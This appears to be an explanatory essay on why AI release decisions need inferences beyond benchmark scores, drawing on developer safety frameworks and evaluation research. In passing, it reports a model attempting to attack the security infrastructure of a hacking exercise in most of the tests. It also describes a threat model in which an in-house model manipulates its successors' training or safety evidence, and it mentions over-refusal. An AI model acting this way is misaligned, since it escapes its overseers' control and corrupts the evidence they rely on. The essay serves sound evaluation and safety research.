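# Why safety and deployment decisions require inferences beyond benchmark tasks

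## What do release decisions ask, and what do benchmark scores report?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that people use to measure and compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code. They answer questions in writing, and can carry out work on a computer once a developer connects them to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Benchmarks cover arithmetic, school science, medical knowledge, programming, finding security flaws in software and many other subjects. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products.

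The same scores also inform higher-stakes decisions about whether a model is too dangerous to release and whether it is safe enough to use where a mistake could kill someone. These decisions depend on what the model will do later, on tasks nobody has tested, but a score only records what it did on the tasks in the test. Predicting the model's later behavior from its score requires an inference, and the score is useful for a safety decision only to the extent that this inference is sound.

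### Scores and what people read into them

Suppose a benchmark consists of 200 sums and a model gets 190 right. Each sum is a tested item, meaning a question or task that the model received. A cautious reader could take the score of 95% to mean only that the model answered 190 of these sums correctly, with this wording and these settings, which is a task-level reading. Most people would also conclude that the model is good at arithmetic and will therefore get most other sums right, which is a construct-level reading. In psychological testing, a construct is an ability or tendency, such as intelligence, that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from behaviour they can observe.

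*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes constructs, such as intelligence, from criteria, which a test can measure directly, such as arithmetic accuracy. It argues that a good arithmetic score may support the claim that a model will work as a calculator, but is unlikely to support the claim that the model is intelligent. Even the claim about calculator use requires an inference beyond the test, because users will give the model sums that the test did not include.

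Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. The same arithmetic test can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Stanford HAI makes this point about GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. It objects that people often use GPQA scores to support inflated claims about reasoning, though it doesn't dispute the test's rigour.

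### Capability, propensity and danger

Safety testing deals with both capability, what a model is able to do, and propensity, what it tends to do. A model may pose a problem in one and not the other. Carter Musheno points out in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a model may obediently help a malicious user, which makes it dangerous even though it behaves as that user intended. Another model may break rules but lack the skill to do much damage.

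OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the company's preparations for releasing a new model, includes a measurement of propensity. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking exercise and tested whether a model would attack the security infrastructure around the exercise instead of solving the tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without the public product's safeguards. That figure measures the model's tendency to attempt such attacks under those conditions, not its capability to succeed against a real company's defences.

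A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. One example comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most serious risks. Specialists wrote questions about five stages of making and using a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. OpenAI uses a model's answers to judge how much it lowers the barriers for someone who wants such a weapon.

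That judgement depends on more than the model. CSIS argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm, and that constraint depends on who is attempting the harm. A model can explain uranium enrichment to a novice without bringing them any closer to a bomb, because they have no centrifuges or uranium. The same explanation might considerably help a state with a civilian nuclear industry. Musheno therefore wants evaluators to specify the harmful outcome, the person or group attempting it, what they already possess, the bottleneck that the model removes and the obstacles that remain. Benchmark questions and scores include very little of this information.

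### The decisions at stake

The most visible decision is whether to release a model. A developer that offers a model through an app or a paid API keeps it on servers the developer controls, and can therefore monitor use, block requests and withdraw access. The developer still has to judge what a very large number of users, a few of them malicious, will manage to do with the model.

Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the model after training, is a bigger step. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back. The developer therefore needs to know what the model could do after other people have modified it. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can put an earlier assessment out of date, and gives extra training during testing as an example of what testers should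 do if the weights will be public.

Developers also decide how to use a model in-house, often before the public knows about it. Staff may let it write code, run experiments and operate company systems with little supervision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers internal deployment under its own heading, separate from research and external deployment. Propensity matters a good deal here because harm could occur without a malicious user. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a bad case in which a model widely used inside an AI company manipulates the training of its successors, or the evidence that people rely on to judge their safety.

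A developer deciding whether to release a model hopes to learn that it cannot, or will not, do some harmful thing, whereas a hospital, bank or ministry deciding whether to adopt one needs to know that it can do a useful thing and will keep doing it. In a hospital, the model must also work for patients whose records were in no test. Good marks on medical exam questions are relevant, but hospital staff work in a hurry, with incomplete notes and contradictory histories. Stanford HAI warns that people now treat benchmark performance as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without sufficient evidence that the proxy holds.

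### OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, phrase by phrase

Several leading developers have tied their decisions to capability thresholds. Each company's safety framework defines the levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Its framework covers harms that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

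A model can meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways. The first is to find flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and build working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits. The model must be able to do this at every level of severity, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A hardened system is one whose owners have taken steps to make it difficult to attack. The second way is to plan and carry out a whole cyberattack of a new kind against hardened targets, given only a general goal. The table breaks down the wording.

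| OpenAI's wording | What a finite test can settle directly | What is left to inference or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "tool-augmented model" | How the model did with the tools it had in the test | How it would do with better ones |
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Whether a given exploit runs, and whether the software's makers already knew of the flaw | Whether the model would find flaws in other software |
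| "of all severity levels" | Whether it produced at least one exploit at each level of an agreed scale | Whether it could do the same in other systems |
| "many" | How many systems it broke into | How many are enough |
| "hardened" and "critical" | Nothing about the model; these words describe the target | Which systems deserve the description |
| "real-world" | Whether an exploit works on a copy of real software | Whether it works on a live system with its own configuration, monitoring and defenders |
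| "without human intervention" | Whether anyone stepped in during the run | How much the testers helped by preparing the target and the tools |
| "novel strategies" | Whether the experts who reviewed the attack had seen it before | Whether it is new to the people who defend such systems |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | What instructions the model received | Whether it would cope with other goals |

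A test can check several of these quite well. If a model produces an exploit, an engineer can run it to see whether it works and read the session log to see whether a person intervened. The parts that are harder to test are "many" and the easily missed "can" in the claim that the model can do all this.

A model that breaks into a system once has shown that it can, but a failed attempt shows only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and computing time it had on that occasion. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and OpenAI says it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in use.

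The word "many" in the threshold has no number attached. If OpenAI set one and drew up an agreed list of hardened critical systems, enough successes on that list would satisfy "many" without any inference to untested systems, but nobody tests on that scale. When OpenAI found in September 2026 that its model Astra meets the threshold, the evidence it described included 20 recent flaws in one browser component, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. That may well be good evidence, but it is a sample, and OpenAI had to infer "many" from it. A finding that a model falls short of the threshold requires a larger inference, because it covers every critical system that the testers left out.

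OpenAI describes its automated evaluations as measuring "proxies" for a threshold, and it sets in advance a level of performance on each that indicates the model may have crossed it. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the results alongside other information. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask human experts to investigate further. If the automated scores stay below the indicative levels, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. That conclusion is an ordinary step in the procedure, and it relies on an inference from tested tasks to untested ones.

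OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union, repeats the Critical cybersecurity wording almost unchanged as its top tier of cyber risk. It also states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not by itself mean the model has reached it. The threshold's wording may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

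### A biological threshold for comparison

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy such weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

This risk is harder to test directly than cybersecurity risk. In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attack a copy of a real browser on an isolated machine and observe a real instance of what they fear. But no responsible tester will give a group of graduates a model and a laboratory to see whether they produce a weapon, so every test item has to be a stand-in, such as a written question, a harmless organism, or a single step of the work.

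The wording also concerns people as much as the model. Whether a model would significantly "help" someone depends on what they could achieve without it. OpenAI makes this comparison explicit in its own threshold for biological assistance to novices, with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 as the baseline. "Serious potential" is an estimate of consequences that depend on the weapon, the target and the public response, so no examination of a model could measure it.

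Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say in detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The thresholds also change. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it revised the one for novel weapons in May. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Such an argument can draw on many kinds of evidence, which suits a claim this broad, but the company admits that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's.

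### Two questions from the laboratory

Steph Batalis (2026), a biochemist who wrote *What Did We Actually Measure?* with CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards AI safety evaluations as experiments. She proposes that people ask the same two questions about them that her graduate journal club asked about a published study each week: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support?

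Her main example is a study in which researchers claim that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein. Their evidence is a Western blot, a laboratory technique that measures how much of a particular protein a sample contains, and it shows less of the protein in treated cells. The cells may be making less of it or breaking it down faster, and measuring the amount doesn't show which. In another example, a drug slows the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells in a dish. It may do nothing for other lung cancers, and in a living animal it may never reach the tumour. Neither experiment is faulty, but the broader claims need further evidence.

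The same problem occurs with simple tests of knowledge. Batalis asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with four options: London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Someone who has never heard of Vientiane can get the second version right by elimination. Likewise, a high score on a multiple-choice benchmark shows that a model can pick the right answer from a list, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could produce without the options.

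Batalis's most useful example comes from biology. Some evaluations give a model published laboratory protocols into which the testers have inserted errors, and score it on how many it finds. That answers her first question. On the second, Batalis holds that the result is not direct evidence that the model can help a person whose experiment has failed, though the two abilities may overlap. In a failed experiment, nobody knows whether the problem is the protocol, the reagents, or the person's technique. Anthropic's threshold is even further from what the test measures, because it concerns people with basic training building a whole weapon. Anyone who cites the protocol score in a release decision needs evidence for each of these further inferences. Batalis does not think this counts against the evaluation. She argues that once people know which part of a claim they measured and which part they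 inferred, they can see which experiment to run next.

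## Why is a strictly task-level reading unable to guide a release decision?

People who build benchmarks sometimes claim very little for them. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), for instance, presents its scores as evidence of observed performance and not of underlying competence. Such modesty suits a research paper, but it causes trouble when a developer has to decide whether to release a model. The argument runs as follows:

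1. Whether it is safe to release a model depends on what the model will do on tasks that nobody has tested.
2. On a strictly task-level reading, a score supports claims about the tested items under the test conditions, and about nothing else.
3. Claims about tested items help to predict behaviour on untested tasks only if a further premise connects the two.
4. That premise is an inference beyond the tested tasks, which the strict reading rules out.
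5. A developer who keeps to the strict reading therefore cannot use the score to decide, and a developer who uses the score has abandoned the strict reading.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 holds for nearly every release. Users will bring requests that no tester thought of. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, also point out that most capabilities of interest have no benchmark because benchmarks take so much effort to build. People already judge these capabilities from a model's results on tests of something else.

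Step 2 follows from the definition of a strict reading, but hardly anyone reads scores that strictly. The school science paper also says that scores are meaningful only to the extent that the questions represent the subject, which is a claim about questions outside the test. A strict reader could not even predict the results of a second run on the same questions, because a model's output is usually partly random. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, cite evidence that answers also change with a question's phrasing, its formatting and the conversation around it.

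Harding and Sharadin's example of Kevin illustrates step 3. Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries and gets every one right. He may be an expert. He may have seen these vases before and memorised the labels. Or he may be separating battered vases from well-kept ones, in a batch where the forgeries happen to be battered. His test record is the same in all three cases, but we would forecast his performance on the next vase differently, so the record alone can't determine the forecast.

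Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the point in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of added assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. Any conclusion that goes beyond the dataset depends on these assumptions as well as the measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the route to a decision into several inferences: from the test questions to similar questions, then to other benchmarks, then to the task in general, and finally to what someone should do. They compare these inferences to the spans of a bridge, since the conclusion can fail if one inference fails, even if the others hold.

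The linking premise can come from outside the test, perhaps from experience with earlier models, as a critic of step 4 might point out. But it is still a claim that results on some tasks are a guide to others, and it needs its own support. A strict reader could consistently refuse to use the score at all, but the developer must still either release the model or hold it back, and both choices rest on some expectation about untested tasks. If expert opinion or a pilot study replaces the score, somebody has to extend that evidence to new cases too.

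### Why a success proves more than a failure

A strictly task-level reading comes closest to guiding a release decision when a model succeeds at a dangerous task. If the model breaks into a copy of a popular browser, the developer knows it can break into that version of that browser with those tools, and that is worrying even without a theory of hacking ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such a success as a lower bound on what the model can do, and argue that a failure doesn't set an upper bound.

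According to a definition that Harding and Sharadin consider common among AI researchers, a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions, such as prompts and tools, under which it does the task reliably. Testers need to find only one such set to show that a model can do a task, but they would have to rule out every set to show that it can't. A failed test is therefore limited evidence about the model's ability to do even that task, let alone others.

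Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting security flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. With better supporting software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Taking the 5% as a ceiling would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

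A correct answer also doesn't always show that a model has the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to answer 57 to whatever comes next, and then asking for the sum of 23 and 34. The model can answer correctly without adding the numbers. This matters less for a working exploit, which does the same damage however the model produced it.

A release decision also depends on how often a success would recur. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an AI agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The experiment showed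 that an agent could do this, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that a single success may reveal little about a typical attempt.

How much a rare success matters depends on the decision. One success in a hundred attempts could be alarming if the task is an attack on a power grid and the attacker can keep trying. The same rate would be useless to a hospital that wants a reliable assistant. The hospital also learns more from a failure than from a success, because one dangerous error proves that the model can make it, while one correct answer gives little assurance about the next patient.

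Claims that something cannot happen are hard to establish in other fields too. In a 2017 competition that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, researchers submitted 160 statistical models that used surveys of more than 4,200 families to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The scores may have been low because the survey was too small or left out facts that mattered. The competition alone could not exclude either explanation, so it did not establish that life outcomes are unpredictable. Anyone who infers from failed tests that a model cannot do some harmful thing (an inability argument) has to exclude similar explanations.

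### What the task-level reader gets right

The strict reading is a reaction to a history of exaggerated claims about what benchmarks measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper argues that benchmarks of "general" ability have the same flaw. A dataset is finite and somebody chose its contents, usually for practical reasons, so it can't represent an ability as open-ended as understanding language.

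One of their cases is GLUE, a set of tests that its creators presented as an evaluation of general language understanding. The creators gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then cut them to eight or nine tasks, partly because some had awkward licences or file formats. The tasks did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, such as working out what a speaker means from the context. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

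The other main case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but in 2011, 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues warn that a good average score on such a dataset can hide poor performance on minority groups and help justify deploying a product.

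In her 2024 essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related complaint about a headline in *Nature*, arguing that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. One of her examples is a system that successfully classified photographs of skin cancers, partly by relying on whether the picture included a ruler, which was less likely in photographs of harmless growths.

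These cases show that people have often drawn the wrong inference, or a much larger one than their evidence could support. They don't show that people can do without inference, and Raji and colleagues don't recommend trying. They want benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks in a stated context. A hospital that follows this advice by testing a model on its own discharge letters still has to infer how the model will perform on next month's letters, but that inference is smaller and easier to check.

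### Could the test be identical to the use?

Step 1 would fail if the test included every task in the intended use, which can happen. Suppose a library wants a model to label 10,000 old photographs, and staff check every label before publishing any. The test has then covered the whole job, so the library doesn't need to judge how the model would do on other photographs. Harding and Sharadin similarly allow that if Kevin works somewhere that contains only vases he has memorised, one might reasonably say that he can detect forgeries there.

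A general release has no such closed list. Testing in realistic conditions helps, and the App Store experiment went further than most tests because the agent dealt with Apple's actual forms and reviewers. But the next app will be different, and Apple may change its procedures. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that results from repeating such a test a year later would not be comparable, partly because the agent could find more information online.

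For the most dangerous uses, a test identical to the real use would mean committing the harm, so somebody always has to argue that a substitute test is close enough to the real use.

### Scores as tripwires

A developer can also attach an action to a score without interpreting the score. It might announce in advance that any model scoring above 80% on a certain biology test will get extra safeguards. When a model scores 84%, staff add the safeguards without having to decide whether the model "understands biology".

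Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes tripwires, which are abilities that would trigger costly safeguards, such as the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He pairs each with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, the test might be to have a model guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly.

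Anthropic described a similar position in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution, without settling whether its models had crossed the threshold.

The tripwire reply is therefore right that a developer can act on the rule without any belief about the model's ability. Choosing the rule does require such a belief, so the developer makes the inference when designing it. A developer could attach safeguards to a chess score just as mechanically, and would prefer a biology test only because they expect its results to be related to biological harm.

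When a model scores below the threshold and the developer releases it without extra safeguards, the developer is treating a poor score as reassurance about tasks outside the test. Karnofsky accepts that this inference needs an argument. He suggests that evaluators design cheaper tests of the abilities a model would need to pass the limit eval, so that failing a cheaper test is evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval.

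A precautionary threshold that many harmless models cross will delay useful products, and it may not persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic found that its uncertainty about the thresholds weakened its case for other companies and governments to take similar measures.

### Prediction without a construct

A developer might find that models with high scores on one test tend to do well at some job, and use the score to predict performance without naming any underlying ability. Similarly, an insurer can charge more in districts with many car thefts without knowing why thieves prefer them.

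There is good evidence that model rankings on a benchmark can hold on new data. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original method, established models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. In another study that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, the ranking of 16 models on ImageNet was almost perfectly preserved on other image datasets. Someone choosing the better of two image classifiers could have relied on the ranking without an account of visual ability.

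This is a serious objection to anyone who thinks a score is useless without a construct, but it doesn't undermine the argument about release decisions, because a statistical prediction about new tasks is itself an inference beyond the tested ones. Barnett and Thiergart illustrate the limits of such predictions with a model that gets 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions. Evaluators can expect it to get about 60% on further questions from the same set, but attackers don't draw their tasks from that set.

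Rankings are also less useful for deciding whether to release a model than for choosing which one to buy. A developer usually needs to know whether a model is above or below some level of danger, and in the ImageNet studies the absolute scores, not the rankings, failed to carry over. Two models can keep the same order on every test whether both are safe or both are dangerous. A statistical link between scores and outcomes also has to be estimated from past outcomes. Software companies have many records of bugs, but nobody has records of enough catastrophes to show which test scores preceded them.

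A score can still serve narrower purposes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that a test may usefully detect the effect of a meaningful change even when it measures a broad capability poorly. It recommends that evaluators state how they intend to interpret the scores and what decision the scores will inform before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

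### Is restraint safer?

Someone who accepts all this might still prefer the strict reading out of caution, since exaggerated claims have done harm and modest ones seem harmless. That is sound advice for a researcher writing up a benchmark, who can report the results and leave the wider question open.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that understating what models can do damages researchers' credibility with people who can see the systems working, and leaves society less able to prepare for more powerful ones. He adds that hype is harmful too. In one of his examples of underclaiming, a 2017 study added misleading sentences to a reading test, and the best systems of the day failed. The strongest scored 39 out of 100 on one altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

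Limiting a claim to the tested tasks can favour release. Suppose testers find that a model breaks into 12 of 15 systems, and they report only that it broke into those 12. The developer could then treat everything else as unproven and release the model. The developer could instead hold the model back until someone proved it safe, but a strictly task-level reading gives no reason for that caution, because it treats the 12 successes as no more relevant to other systems than a score of zero.

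Overclaiming about what a test measures can be just as dangerous. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note that the European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk. They argue that this classification may create a false sense of security if the benchmarks don't capture that risk.

### Inference without a single underlying ability

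A release decision requires an inference from tested tasks to untested ones. This does not mean that a single underlying ability, such as "reasoning" or "hacking skill", explains a model's results on both. Much of the evidence for a decision can support conclusions broader than a strict task-level reading allows but narrower than a full construct-level reading.

Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might infer that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The textbook claim is much smaller, and anyone can check it by giving the model the questions. It also doesn't have to rely on a claim about "mathematical reasoning", because it links one measurable performance to another. Evaluators need more evidence the further their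 claims go beyond what they measured.

Even those who want an underlying account have several to choose from. Jo and Wilson point out that an ordinary average treats every question as equally informative about a model's capability. A common alternative, item response theory, uses a hidden ability θ and gives the probability of a correct answer to question *i* as

σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ is how strongly success depends on the ability, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Two models with the same average can then receive different ability estimates, if they made their mistakes on different questions.

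Other accounts replace the single ability with a list of skills. For example, the sum 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction. In one version, a model must have every skill that a task requires, while in another, any one of them is enough. Skills may also form a network in which some depend on others. The choice of account affects what evaluators should expect on an untested task. If performance depends on a single ability, a model that does well on hard hacking tasks should manage most easier ones. If a task requires every skill on a list, a model that lacks one of them could fail.

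The names of benchmarks are a poor guide to which account is right. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared their rankings. If reasoning and knowledge were clearly separate abilities, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge test, but often they did not. One general ability could produce that pattern, but so could developers' habit of improving many skills at once. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only social bias test that companies report when they release a model, tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than the other bias benchmarks.

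Constructs can still be useful. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that a well-measured capability can predict performance on unseen examples, because evaluators can compare what the model can do with what each new task demands. It concedes that such measurement is difficult for large, general-purpose models. Unlike a direct link between two tests, a successful measurement lets evaluators forecast performance on tasks that nobody had thought of when the tests took place, and malicious users are likely to think of some.

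## What justifies generalising from tested items to untested ones?

A developer can support an inference from tested tasks to untested ones by sampling the test items fairly, relying on a theory of what the tasks require, comparing the results with those of other tests, or predicting results on new items and checking the predictions. Each method depends on assumptions that are often harder to meet in a safety decision than in ordinary product testing.

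*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, warns that people can overlook weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is supposed to measure. They may then base scientific claims and policy on poor evidence. The review offers a checklist for building new benchmarks.

### Sampling from a defined domain

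A polling company can estimate the views of millions from 1,000 voters if it picks them at random from a known population. Testers can do the same with tasks, without a theory of the model's abilities. If they have a complete list of the tasks that matter and pick some at random, the model's success rate on the sample estimates its success rate on the whole list, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows.

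A hospital could come close to this by drawing 500 discharge letters at random from its files, though it would still be assuming that future letters will be similar. Benchmark makers rarely have such a list. Salaudeen and colleagues note that experts wrote the questions in GPQA, the science benchmark, which helps make them relevant, but that the selection may still neglect some topics within biology, physics and chemistry.

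The wording of the questions is a sample too. Jo and Wilson describe a test item as the result of two draws, one for the question and one for its phrasing. Benchmarks usually contain one version of each question, all produced by the same people or process. If their style happens to suit a model, its score will be too high, and adding more questions in that style won't correct it. Testers can reduce the problem by asking each question in several ways, although they can't know exactly how real users will phrase their questions.

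Sampling works less well for misuse, because nobody has a list of the attacks people will attempt. Even with such a list, a low average success rate could mislead, because attackers can concentrate on the systems where the model succeeds.

### Relying on a theory of the capability

If testers can't list the tasks, they can try to work out what the tasks require and whether the model has it. Jo and Wilson argue that every use of a score as evidence of capability already assumes some theory of this kind, even if nobody states it. Reporting a simple average, for instance, fits classical test theory, which treats a score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

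φ = θ + ε

The errors must average out to zero and have nothing to do with ability. That is a fairly reasonable assumption about people, who have good and bad days, but Jo and Wilson argue that AI models violate it, because phrasing, settings and context shift a model's results systematically. Their revised equation has a term for each:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here *i* is the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of its phrasing, r(h) is the effect of the settings, g(c) is the effect of the context, and the dots stand for further influences. A test that uses one phrasing, one group of settings and one context can't separate these effects from the ability θᵢ. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (successfully showing it).

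Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available models on eight small tasks and analysed the results under four theories. Simple averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model was equally accurate on tasks about word categories and sarcasm, and its estimated ability under item response theory was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier.

The theories that divide ability into skills also differed. In one, poor results on film recommendations could count only against a model's social reasoning. Another included world knowledge as a separate skill, and many of the same mistakes counted against that instead, so the models' estimated social reasoning was much higher.

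A wrong theory can make a model look safer than it is. If testers wrongly believe that an attack requires every skill on a list, they will expect a model that lacks one skill to fail, when it may succeed without that skill. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators state what a higher score should mean and repeat the analysis under other plausible theories. If the conclusion changes with the theory, the developer has a reason to gather more evidence before releasing the model.

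### Agreement with other tests

Another approach is to check whether different tests of the same ability give similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the many benchmarks of mathematical reasoning as an example. If they all measure that ability, their scores should agree to some degree, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

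This approach assumes that tests agree because they measure the same ability, but a study from September 2026 shows that they can agree for other reasons. Desai and colleagues compared the rankings of 53 models, starting with 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark, for example as "reasoning" or "bias", based on what its makers said it measured. They excluded eight benchmarks from the main analysis, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with the answer format.

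Scores on benchmarks with the same safety label were often only weakly correlated. For refusal, unsafe content detection and bias, some correlations were near zero or negative, so a model could do well on one test and badly on another with the same label.

Test format had a surprisingly large effect on rankings. One multiple-choice test of refusal gave rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with free-text answers. When Desai and colleagues estimated both effects together, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared label did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified format only by whether another language model marks the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared label no longer predicted greater agreement.

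If three multiple-choice biology tests agree, a developer might still have much less evidence than three independent results would provide. Agreement between a written test, a practical exercise and a trial with users would be more convincing, because they are less likely to share the same flaw.

Some labels did identify a real difference. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests designed to measure a separate problem, over-refusal, by penalising models for rejecting harmless requests. The findings also held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, although all the tests used only a single exchange with the model.

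A test can be good even if its items agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns and which combines five signs that needn't rise and fall together. "Safety" may similarly cover several tendencies, in which case a developer should test each one rather than expect a good result on one to predict the others.

### Predicting results on new items

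A more direct check is to predict how a model will do on new items and then test it on them. Correct predictions support further predictions of the same kind, provided the later items resemble the ones in the check. Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, shows how much the type of new item matters.

The rankings of comparable models hardly changed across 264,761 paraphrased questions, with a rank correlation above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. However, two models that both scored 100% on the original questions differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to paraphrase.

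Scores fell when the structure of the tasks changed. On ARC-AGI, a series of abstract problem-solving tests, scores dropped from 84.6% on the second version to 0.37% on the third, which uses interactive games instead of fixed puzzles. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, scores fell from 93.9% on the Verified version to 77.8% on the Pro version, but the ranking stayed the same. Paul recorded these scores for the paper, and newer models may have narrowed the gaps.

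As with ImageNet, a stable ranking helps someone choose between models but doesn't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A prediction of about 84.6% on the third version of ARC-AGI would have been far off.

A model may score lower on a new test because its ability fails to carry over or because the questions are harder. To tell these explanations apart, testers need a measure of difficulty that applies to both tests.

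### ADeLe: matching abilities to demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 scales to rate what each question demands. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

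The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 could answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used written descriptions of each level to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings on a sample of questions agreed well with those of five of the researchers.

To measure a model's abilities, the researchers give it the questions and plot its success rate against the level of demand. For each scale, they use only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that failures are more likely to reflect the ability of interest. They then fit a curve of roughly this form:

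P(success) = σ(k(a − d))

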